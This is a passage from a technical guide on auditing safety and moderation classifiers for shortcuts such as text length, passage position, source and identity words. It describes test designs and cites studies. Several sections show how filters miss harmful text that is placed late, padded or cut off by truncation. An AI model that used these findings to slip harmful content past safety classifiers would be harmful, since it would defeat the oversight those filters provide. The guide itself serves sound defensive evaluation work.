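| Yelp | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| MNLI | 100.0% | 13.3% | 34.1% |
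| QNLI | 100.0% | 0.0% | 46.3% |

Baillargeon and Lamontagne ruled out the possibility that short negative reviews are harder to classify. They trained RoBERTa on the unaltered datasets and ran it on the same test sets, and its accuracy on the two patterns differed by at most 1.2 points. The perfect scores are also a warning sign that a classifier may be relying on a shortcut, because the model trained on unaltered Yelp data reached only 98%.

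Real classes usually overlap in length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the experiment with partial overlap. At 50% overlap on Yelp, for example, positive reviews had up to 230 tokens and negative reviews had at least 90.

| Overlap in length | Amazon, same pattern | Amazon, reversed | Yelp, same pattern | Yelp, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (92% Amazon, 88% Yelp) | 95% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
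| 80% | 97% | 77% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 50% overlap, the Yelp classifier scored 99% on texts that followed its training pattern but got most of the reversed texts wrong, so a team that tested only on the first kind would miss the problem. Even at 80% overlap, accuracy on reversed Amazon reviews fell by 17 points. An auditor shouldn't dismiss a length difference just because the two distributions look mostly alike.

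The models that Warstadt and colleagues tested made little use of length, but the sentences were short and the alternative features were grammatical. Here the alternative was sentiment, and RoBERTa still relied more on length, even though it learns sentiment easily.

### Where the network picks up length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained three parts of RoBERTa one at a time on data where the classes did not overlap in length. They tested each part on data with the same length pattern and on data with the pattern reversed. The embedding layer, which turns tokens and their positions into numbers, learned nothing useful and scored about 55% on both. That is surprising, since a text's last position number is its length. The encoder layers, which combine information across the text, scored 100% on the same pattern and 0% on the reversed one. The classification head, the small output layer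 on top, scored 98% on the same pattern and 51% on the reversed one.

The result for the head is relevant to probes because a head trained on top of an unchanged network works much like a probe. This head could extract a good deal of information about length from the network's activations, even though nobody had trained the network to represent length.

Averaging gives another route. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that the average of a text's token vectors tends to get smaller as the text grows. Suppose each token's vector is a common mean $\mu$ plus an independent deviation with total variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared size of the average over $N$ tokens is then

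$$E\lVert \bar h\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The deviations cancel out in long texts, so the size of the average roughly indicates the number of tokens averaged. Real tokens aren't independent, but the tendency is the same.

Prompted models can also learn to use length as a cue from labelled examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that models learned this bias on HANS even when the classes differed in length by only three tokens, and that the bias was stronger with more examples. An operator who adds five short harmful examples and five long harmless ones to a moderation prompt may therefore teach the model to classify by length.

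### Two repairs for length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tried two changes to the training data. In the first, they deleted every example whose length fell outside the range that both classes shared. In the second, they changed the length of examples by having RoBERTa fill in blanks. They inserted blanks into short examples to lengthen them, and replaced pairs of words in long examples with a single blank to shorten them. The table gives accuracy on the whole, unaltered test set.

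| Dataset and overlap | No repair | Examples deleted | Examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon, 0% | 53.2% | not possible | 62.8% |
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp, 0% | 56.0% | not possible | 69.0% |

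Deletion restored nearly all the lost accuracy, but these datasets are huge, and a misuse team may have only a few thousand harmful examples. Deletion also leaves the classifier without very short or very long training texts. Rewriting helped most where the overlap was low. On Yelp, it made results worse at 80% overlap and made almost no difference at 50%, although the paper's text describes the 50% case as a success.

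All these figures come from single training runs on older encoders. A 100-point gap is too large to be an accident of one run, and RoBERTa-large, Electra and BigBird all failed in the same way on Yelp. The 0.7-point difference between 74.6% and 73.9% could easily be noise. A current guard model may not show the same percentages.

### When the answer is always in the first sentence

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) did a similar experiment with position. Their models had to mark the words in a passage that answered a question. From SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, they kept the 28,263 training examples whose answer was in the first sentence. For comparison, they drew a random sample of the same size from all 87,599 training examples. The scores below are F1, which here measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

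| Model and training data | All test questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random sample | 85.1 | | |
| BERT, first-sentence answers | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| BiDAF, first-sentence answers | 27.9 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| XLNet, first-sentence answers | 45.3 | 87.2 | 16.8 |

BiDAF is an older reading model. XLNet encodes the distance between words instead of their positions in the text, which helped a little. Training on answers from the second, third or fourth sentence also produced a bias, though it was milder in BERT.

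Two variations help explain what happened. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage down to its first sentence, BERT's score on the full test set rose to 81.2. The answers were in the same places as before, but BERT no longer had any later text to learn to ignore. Shuffling the sentences of each training passage raised the score about as much, to 81.9.

Their best repair left the passages alone. During training, they multiplied the model's probability for each word by a fixed bonus for words in the first sentence:

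$$\hat p_i \propto p_i\,e^{g c_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability that the answer starts at word $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if that word is in the first sentence and 0 otherwise, and $g$ sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus already favours the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to do so and has to learn which words answer the question. The researchers removed the bonus for testing. With $g=1$, the bonus is a factor of only 2.7, and BERT scored 42.2. When the model learned $g$ during training, $g$ averaged 7.4, a factor of about 1,700, and BERT scored 81.6.

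A filter doesn't output a position, so we shouldn't expect a moderation dataset with the same flaw to cause a drop this large. To estimate the effect on filters, we need evidence from models that give a single judgement on a whole text.

### Position in newer models

Search engines match queries to documents using embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. Some filters are built on the same models. These models often give more weight to the beginning of a text than to the rest. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared text-embedding-3-large's embedding of a whole text with its embeddings of the text's parts. The similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. However, *PosIR* (2026) describes a model that gives more weight to the end.

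Writers tend to put important things first, which could explain why text embedding models give extra weight to the first sentence. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) reports that after the researchers shuffled the sentences, whichever sentence came first still got extra weight, which shows that the weight depends on position rather than content. A model could still have learned this preference from ordinary texts and applied it to shuffled ones, so the result doesn't show that the architecture causes it.

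Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, distinguished between the two explanations by controlling where the answer appeared in the training documents. They fine-tuned each of eight models separately on four sets of about 41,000 examples with the same mix of document lengths. The text that answered the query was always at the beginning in one set, always in the middle in another and always at the end in a third. The fourth set was an even mix. All eight models came to favour the position they had been trained on, including one with no explicit encoding of position. After training on beginnings, ModernBERT-large scored 0.78 for evidence at the beginning and 0.45 for evidence at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on ends, it scored 0.48 for evidence at the beginning and 0.74 for evidence at the end.

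The even mix reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87% and lowered average performance little or not at all on tests that controlled for position. On three standard benchmarks, however, the models trained on beginnings had the best average, 0.39 compared with 0.35 for the even mix. In two of those benchmarks, most of the evidence is near the beginning, so using the shortcut raises scores.

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, provide the closest test of a classifier. They studied Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and by default reads at most 512 tokens, including the question. They inserted short texts with known answers into 1,800-token documents of office boilerplate. Accuracy was 60.5% when the text came at the start and 38.4% when 100 tokens came before it. When the text lay wholly beyond the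 token limit, accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing. The model's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had received the relevant text, so an operator couldn't have found the cut texts by looking for low-confidence answers.

Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens added only six points overall. Further training on long documents raised accuracy on visible text to 68%, but it was no better than further training on short texts when the filler came from other classification tasks instead of boilerplate. Language models wrote and labelled the texts, and Khan and T tested a single model family, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about other filters. The lack of a warning should concern anyone whose filter truncates text, because none of the original test texts was long enough to reach the cut and ordinary testing would never have revealed it.

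### Reward models and the risk of overcorrecting

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people chose the one they preferred. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the chosen answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

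Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they made a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded correct one of about 480. A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model based on DeBERTa was near chance with the concise answers and did much better with the padded ones. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have caused the reversal. In multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy varied by 2 to 28% depending on the position of the correct option.

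Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by finding the direction in the model's activations that separates long correct answers from concise ones, and subtracting it. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Balancing the data can have worse side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which balancing weakened the correlation but also lowered agreement with human preferences, and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Length is sometimes part of what makes an answer good. It is rarely relevant to a filter's decision, but a fix can still overcorrect, so a team should run its length test in both directions after any fix.

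### Four cues that people call position

"The harm is at the end" can mean several things, and a classifier may use one of them and ignore the others.

| Cue | What it means | How it could come to predict harm | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Number of tokens before the passage | Harmful prompts open with the request | Add harmless text before the passage |
| Relative position | Share of the text before the passage | Harm is always in the last tenth | Add harmless text after the passage |
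| Turn number | Which message contains the passage | A script always turns harmful at message five | Insert short harmless exchanges |
| Speaker of the last turn | Whether the user or the assistant spoke last | Harmful logs end with a reply, harmless ones with a question | Add or remove a harmless final reply |

Suppose a harmful passage starts after 900 tokens of a 1,000-token text. Adding 9,000 tokens after the passage leaves its absolute position at 900 but moves its relative position from 0.9 to 0.09. This also makes the text ten times as long, so separating the effect of position from that of length requires another 10,000-token version with the passage elsewhere. Turn number is a separate measure of position, because a fifth message may start after 60 tokens or 60,000.

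### Building a reversed-length test set

An auditor can often build this set without writing new texts. The auditor measures the length of each held-out text with the filter's own tokenizer, finds the threshold that best separates the two classes, and collects the texts on the wrong side of it. In the earlier length-filter example, these are the eight exceptions.

Eight long harmful texts are too few to rely on. At that rate, the team would need 5,000 held-out harmful texts to find 100 long ones, so it will probably have to create some. It can put harmful requests inside longer harmless messages and cut long harmless emails down to a single question. A person should check that each label is still correct. The team should also add the same padding to harmless texts, or it can't tell whether the filter reacted to the length or to the padding.

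The auditor then compares recall and the false positive rate on the two patterns, at the threshold the team plans to release. A filter that relies on length should do worse on both measures when the pattern is reversed. If only recall gets worse, long harmful texts may be harder to classify, and a second classifier trained on length-matched data can show whether they are, as in Baillargeon and Lamontagne's control. Filters that check a response while a model is still writing it need a finer breakdown by length, because a longer response has more chances to cross the threshold. *TRACE* (2026) sorts harmful and safe responses separately into five groups by length, and reports that an overall false positive rate can hide the fact that false positives are concentrated in long responses.

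### Building a moved-passage test set

In this set, the same passage appears at different points in the same surrounding text. The total length is fixed so that the effect of position isn't confused with dilution, in which adding more harmless text weakens a harmful passage's influence.

1. Choose harmful passages that the filter catches when they stand alone. Misses on the others would reveal nothing about position.
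2. Collect harmless filler from several sources that the training data doesn't include. Khan and T's results changed with the kind of filler, so one kind isn't enough.
3. Fix the total length and insert each passage at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, always between sentences. Keep the filler in the same order.
4. Insert harmless passages of similar length at the same points, to measure false positives.
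5. Record how much of each passage survives truncation, and report passages that were wholly cut separately. No classifier can detect text it never receives.
6. Repeat with other total lengths, to separate absolute from relative position.

The smallest useful test for a position cue uses two texts per passage, one with the passage first and one with it last, as in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025). *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) uses a fuller design, which combines four lengths from 600 to 6,000 tokens with four shares of harmful text from 5% to 50%. It places the harmful text at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or throughout, and repeats each setting 128 times.

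Yu and colleagues summarise results of this kind with a position sensitivity index, which is one minus the ratio of the worst score to the best. If a filter's recall is 90% at the beginning, 60% in the middle and 75% at the end, the index is $1-60/90\approx0.33$. A filter that catches 10% of harmful passages at every position has a perfect index of zero, so the index should always be reported with the recall figures.

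Testing for position cues in conversations requires moving whole exchanges, but some can't be moved because their meaning depends on earlier messages. For example, "Now give me the quantities" is harmful only after the messages that establish what the quantities are for.

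## Checking the training data for cues that predict the label

An auditor who has the labelled training data can search it for cues before running the filter at all. This takes little more than counting and training a few small classifiers, and it produces a list of suspects to test on the filter itself. The steps are:

1. List candidate cues, including length, turn count, source, formatting and every word in the vocabulary. Read the instructions that annotators or a text-generating model received, because they often explain a cue.
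2. Compute each cue for every example, using the filter's own tokenizer for length.
3. Measure how strongly each cue is linked with the label.
4. Correct for the number of cues tested.
5. Repeat the measurement on data that played no part in choosing the cues.

The advice about instructions comes from SNLI, the inference dataset in which a classifier labeled 67% of examples correctly without seeing the premise. SNLI's guidelines showed workers an entailed sentence containing "animals" and "outdoors" and a neutral one ending in "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues found that, across the dataset, similar generic nouns were associated with entailment and purpose clauses with the neutral label.

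### Measuring one cue

Suppose a team has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts and wants to know whether length predicts the label. These counts are invented:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2,000 tokens | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| 2,000 tokens or fewer | 940 | 760 | 1,700 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the cue:

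$$\text{OR}=\frac{240/60}{760/940}\approx 4.9$$

The odds that a text is harmless are about five times as high among long texts as among short ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 to 6.7. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link between length and label. If any of the counts is zero, the odds ratio becomes zero or infinite, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to every count.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a cue $c$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

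$$\text{PMI}(c,y)=\log_2\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between long texts and the harmless label is $\log_2\frac{0.12}{0.15\times0.5}\approx0.68$, where zero would mean independence. Mutual information is the average of PMI over all combinations of cue and label, weighted by how common each combination is. Here it is about 0.05 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to specify the label. Mutual information also works for cues with many values, such as the source of a text.

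The third measure comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. Their z-statistic measures how far the share of a label among texts with the cue lies from the share expected by chance:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts with the cue, $\hat p$ is the share of them that have the label, and $p_0$ is the expected share, which is 0.5 in this dataset. With $\hat p=0.8$ and $n=300$, $z$ is about 10.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

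The same table gives a very large z-statistic but only 0.05 bits of mutual information because 85% of the texts are short, and knowing that a text is short barely helps predict its label. A filter that flagged every text up to 2,000 tokens would be right on only 59% of the texts. It would also miss all 60 long harmful ones, so low mutual information is no reason to drop a cue from the list.

### Rare words, common words and many tests

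PMI does not account for the amount of evidence, so a word that occurs in only one text, if that text is labeled harmful, gets the highest possible PMI for that label. Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the raw counts by adding 100, which moved rare words down the ranking. Gardner and colleagues argue that such cutoffs are arbitrary and that ranking by PMI overlooks common words weakly associated with a label. In SNLI, the common words "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label.

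When every word is tested, some will look like cues by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so a significance level of 0.01 would produce about 280 such false cues. Gardner and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and raises the threshold for $z$ to about 5. In a balanced dataset with two labels, a word found only in harmful texts would then need to occur in 25 of them. A word found in 10,000 texts would cross the threshold if about 52.5% of those texts were harmful.

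The Bonferroni correction is strict. A looser method such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among the flagged cues, is often good enough for a first screen because the auditor will test those cues on the filter anyway.

An audit of a filter trained on long texts should count the texts that contain a word, not each appearance of the word. Gardner and colleagues counted each appearance as a separate observation, which is reasonable for one-sentence texts. But in a conversation of 5,000 tokens, a single user who writes "reactor" 40 times would count as 40 observations. The auditor should also group prompts generated from the same template before computing $z$, because they aren't independent observations.

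A larger dataset makes more cues significant without making them any more predictive. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose a word is equally common under both labels, but the person collecting the data throws away a share $r$ of the harmless texts that contain it. The share of harmful texts among those that remain is

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid\text{word})=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

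If $r$ is one half, two thirds of the texts with the word will be harmful, however many texts the team collects. The z-statistic is therefore best for discarding words whose association with the label could be due to chance, and the odds ratio is best for ranking the remaining words.

### Which held-out data to use

A random held-out sample can expose a cue that predicts the label only by chance, but it has the same correlations as the source it came from. To find out whether a cue comes from the way the team collected its data, the auditor has to hold out whole sources and check whether the cue still predicts the label in them.

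Synthetic data makes it harder to find a separate source of test data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could label hypotheses written by language models without seeing the premise, much as they could with human-written ones. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models' text contains similar cues. A team that generates its training data with one language model and its test data with another may therefore find the same cue in both and mistake it for a property of harmful text.

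### Partial-input baselines

Testing cues one at a time doesn't show how well they predict the label together. A partial-input baseline gives an idea of this by withholding something the task requires. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, the auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set.

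The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypothesis, yet on MNLI it was right about 54% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. Hypothesis length helped it on SNLI, where half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were labelled neutral.

They also used the baseline's results to build a harder test, labeling the examples it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". They then ran three leading models of the time, which saw both sentences, on each set. The best model scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, a gap of about 21 points. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with cues, since examples that a simple classifier gets wrong may also be difficult for other reasons. Still, the hard set takes little extra work to build,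 and it shows a difference that the overall score doesn't.

### A classifier that never reads the text

An auditor can check a filter's training data by training a classifier to predict the label without the text, using only the token count, the number of turns, the source and some formatting features. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) lists useful formatting features for this test: counts for each speaker, punctuation, digits and the share of capital letters. The classifier should be able to combine cues, as a small set of decision trees can, because short texts may be harmful when they come from one source but not another.

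That audit covered a dataset of conversation excerpts labelled harmful, productive or neutral. A classifier given only facts about how the researchers constructed each excerpt, such as its source dataset and template family, reached a macro-F1 of 0.9946 out of 1. This is partly unsurprising because one of the fields was the origin of the label, which may come close to revealing the label itself. A deployed filter would receive none of these fields.

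The check should include the dataset each example came from, because a classifier can often infer it from the text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label every prompt in those 11 correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier that read a language model's activations identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

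Fomin, who works for a security company, then tested the probes in two ways. He measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when he held each dataset out of training in turn. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because a held-out dataset may contain kinds of attack that the others lack. Accuracy also fell by about 12.5 points on a group of datasets that contained both labels, so single-label datasets were not the only problem.

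*SoK* (2025) describes a corpus of 445,752 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. Before training on a large collection like this, a team should count the prompts with each label from each source and see how many sources supply both labels.

### Reading the score

The auditor should run the metadata-only classifier twice, with and without the source, and compare each score with what guessing would achieve. Shuffling the labels and retraining several times shows how far a score can differ from that level by chance. If the filter scores 97% and the metadata-only classifier scores 95%, the filter's test result is almost no evidence that it detects harmful requests. A metadata-only score of 60% is harder to interpret because it could come from weak cues spread over the whole dataset or from a near-perfect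 cue in a small part of it, so the auditor should also break the score down by source and length.

An auditor can find out which cues matter by removing them in groups. Testing cues one at a time can miss their effect when they overlap, because the remaining cues still provide much of the same information. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested groups of cues in a revised version of TruthfulQA, which asks a language model to choose the true answer from two. A classifier with six surface features and no access to the question reached an AUC of 0.715. Removing features individually changed the AUC too little to rank most of them, but removing all the features that measured negation lowered it to 0.592.

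Two models can have the same accuracy without using the same method. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined datasets of logs from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Models are tested on whether they can find the step where a run went wrong. On one dataset, GPT-4.1 read the log as it grew, while a word-counting classifier judged each turn in isolation. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but they were both right on only 36. An auditor should therefore compare the classifier being audited with the baseline example by example, and report its accuracy on the examples the baseline gets wrong.

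Deleting the examples that contain a cue can make the problem worse. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Matching the two classes is safer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) selected harmless conversations to match its harmful ones in surface form and number of turns. After any repair, a team should run the metadata-only classifier again.

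### Is every predictive word a spurious cue?

The screen will flag hundreds of words, and researchers disagree about how to treat the ones that seem legitimate for the filter to use.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem, which they define as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means that $p(y\mid x_i)=0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. "Amazing" may predict a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and judges the whole sentence.

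Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that treating every correlation between a word and the label as spurious groups very different words together. Suppose 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive because reviewers mostly like it. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because changing that word doesn't change the correct label. Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show that all words become uninformative only if several probabilities balance exactly, which will almost never happen in real language. He concludes that statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations, so someone who knows the task has to.

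Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a feature relates to a label, rather than only classifying the feature as spurious or not. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in a text that has it changes the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label changes the correct label to that label. They call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, but distinguish irrelevant features, which also have low necessity, from features that a reader needs to determine the label but can't rely on alone.

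These positions treat the word "bomb" differently. In a hypothetical misuse dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, 160 of the 200 texts containing the word are harmful. The z-statistic is about 8.5, so Gardner and colleagues would call the correlation spurious. But replacing "bomb" with "birdhouse" in "How do I build a bomb?" makes the request harmless, so the word is a legitimate part of the decision by Eisenstein's criterion. Adding "bomb" to a harmless text seldom makes the text harmful, since it may refer to bath bombs, box-office bombs or the history of Hiroshima. Joshi and colleagues would say the word has low sufficiency and, in many requests, high necessity.

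| Word | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein | What to check in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza" in reviews | Spurious | Spurious | Swapping the word shouldn't change the verdict |
| "Amazing" in reviews | Spurious | Not spurious | The verdict should change with "not amazing" |
| "Hypothetically" in prompts | Spurious | Spurious | Removing the word shouldn't change the verdict |
| "Bomb" in prompts | Spurious | Not spurious | Harmless texts with the word should pass, and harmful ones without it should not |

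For an audit, Eisenstein's criterion seems the better guide to what needs fixing. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built to classify reviews accurately can benefit from using the word "amazing"; they are concerned with testing whether a machine understands language. Their z-statistic is still useful for screening, because it flags words like "pizza" as well as words like "bomb", and a person can then decide which ones are a problem.

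Balancing every word across the labels would not remove all shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often under both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing longer and longer combinations of words eventually removes everything a model could learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that readers need default meanings when context is missing. A filter that receives only "bomb instructions" has to make some assumption, and a dataset in which "bomb" is neutral would give it no basis for one.

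### What the data check leaves open

Even when a cue predicts the label, a model may barely use it. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (2022), Liusie, Raina and colleagues reduced texts to their stop words, such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled them. BERT models trained on these shuffled words still got between 58% and 77% right on six two-label datasets, where guessing would give 50%. But when the researchers trained BERT on complete film reviews and tested it on tweets, its predictions followed the reviews' stop-word pattern only mildly. A network of the same design without pretraining followed it more closely.

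Xu and Gao found that in one agent's logs, the written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was almost always right. Adding plausible reasoning to the later steps lowered accuracy by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but by between 31 and 99 points for models fine-tuned on those logs. Inspecting the data can reveal such a cue, but only changing the cue and running each model can show how much that model relies on it.

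A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline scores near chance. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by encoding each label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word alone predicted the label, so a classifier given only one of the sentences could do no better than guess, while a classifier given both could work out the label from the code words. The same could happen in a filter's data if harmful texts were short in English and long in Spanish, and harmless texts were the reverse. Neither length nor language alone would predict the label, so a metadata-only classifier would find the pattern only if it received both and could combine them.

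They found a milder case in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which should be nearly useless to a person, raised the score to 74.6%, so the classifier could now solve 15% of the examples that had counted as "hard". One of them paired the noun "camera" with a hypothesis about a crying boy. People in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, so the classifier correctly answered "contradiction" without knowing what the boy in the premise was doing. A near-chance result should therefore be reported with the cues the classifier received and whether it could combine them, because the result rules out nothing else.

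## Changing one cue at a time to see whether the classifier uses it

The data check gives an auditor a list of cues that predict the label. To find out which ones the filter uses, the auditor changes one cue in a text without changing the correct label, then runs the filter on both versions, which are called a counterfactual pair. "How do locks work?" and "HOW DO LOCKS WORK?" differ only in their capitals, so if the filter flags one and passes the other, the capitals changed the result. The auditor doesn't need the training data or the model's weights for this test, so it also works on prompted language models and other companies' products.

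If the filter returns a score, the auditor averages the change over $n$ pairs:

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[p(\text{edited}_j)-p(\text{original}_j)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the filter gives to the label the cue predicts. If the filter relies on the cue, removing the cue should lower $p$. The test compares each text with a copy that lacks the cue, so differences between texts, such as one request being blunter than another, cancel out.

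When a filter returns only a verdict, the auditor counts the verdicts that change. Suppose removing a cue from 200 texts changes 18 verdicts from "flag" to "pass" and 4 from "pass" to "flag". If the cue had no effect, about half of the 22 changes should go in each direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

### Checklists and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, which organises such tests into three types. A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels, often generated from a template. An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't change the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes an edit that should push the answer one way, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline. Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so a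 team can run them on unlabelled user messages.

The table shows how often four invariance edits changed the predictions of three commercial sentiment services and two fine-tuned encoders. The researchers tested the commercial services in November 2019.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
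| Change a neutral word, such as "the" to "our" | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

Changing place names altered 20.8% of Google's verdicts, but changing a neutral word altered 16.2%, so much of the place-name effect may be general instability. RoBERTa was less sensitive to place names than to neutral words. An auditor therefore needs a control edit, which changes about as much of the text but leaves the suspected cue alone.

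Checklists still depend on people to think of the tests. In one of the CheckList paper's user studies, practitioners who used the method wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs.

A filter that flags everything passes every invariance test, because its output never changes. Contrast sets expose this failure with small edits that change the correct label. For a misuse filter, "How do I get into my neighbour's email?" could become "How do I keep my neighbour out of my email?" Most of the words stay the same, so a filter that relies on them will tend to give both questions the same label.

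Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. On IMDb film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the original reviews and 93.9% on a sample of the edited ones, so the edited reviews weren't much harder to judge. BERT classified both versions of a review correctly in 77.8% of cases, a measure called contrast consistency. This is about the lowest value possible given the two accuracies, because $93.8+84.2-100=78.0$. When BERT failed on a pair, it nearly always got one version right, which means it gave both versions the same label.

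For most of the datasets, each edit took an expert one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues advise writing the edits without looking at a model's outputs, so that the set isn't tailored to that model's faults. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, since nobody can label every possible text near the original. The same is true of counterfactual pairs.

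### Names of groups in toxicity filters

Identity terms, such as "gay", "black" or "Muslim", are among the best-studied cues in content moderation. Abusive comments often attack people for belonging to a group, so the group's name predicts abuse in the training data. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "She makes me happy to be gay", which a model may label abusive because of the word "gay".

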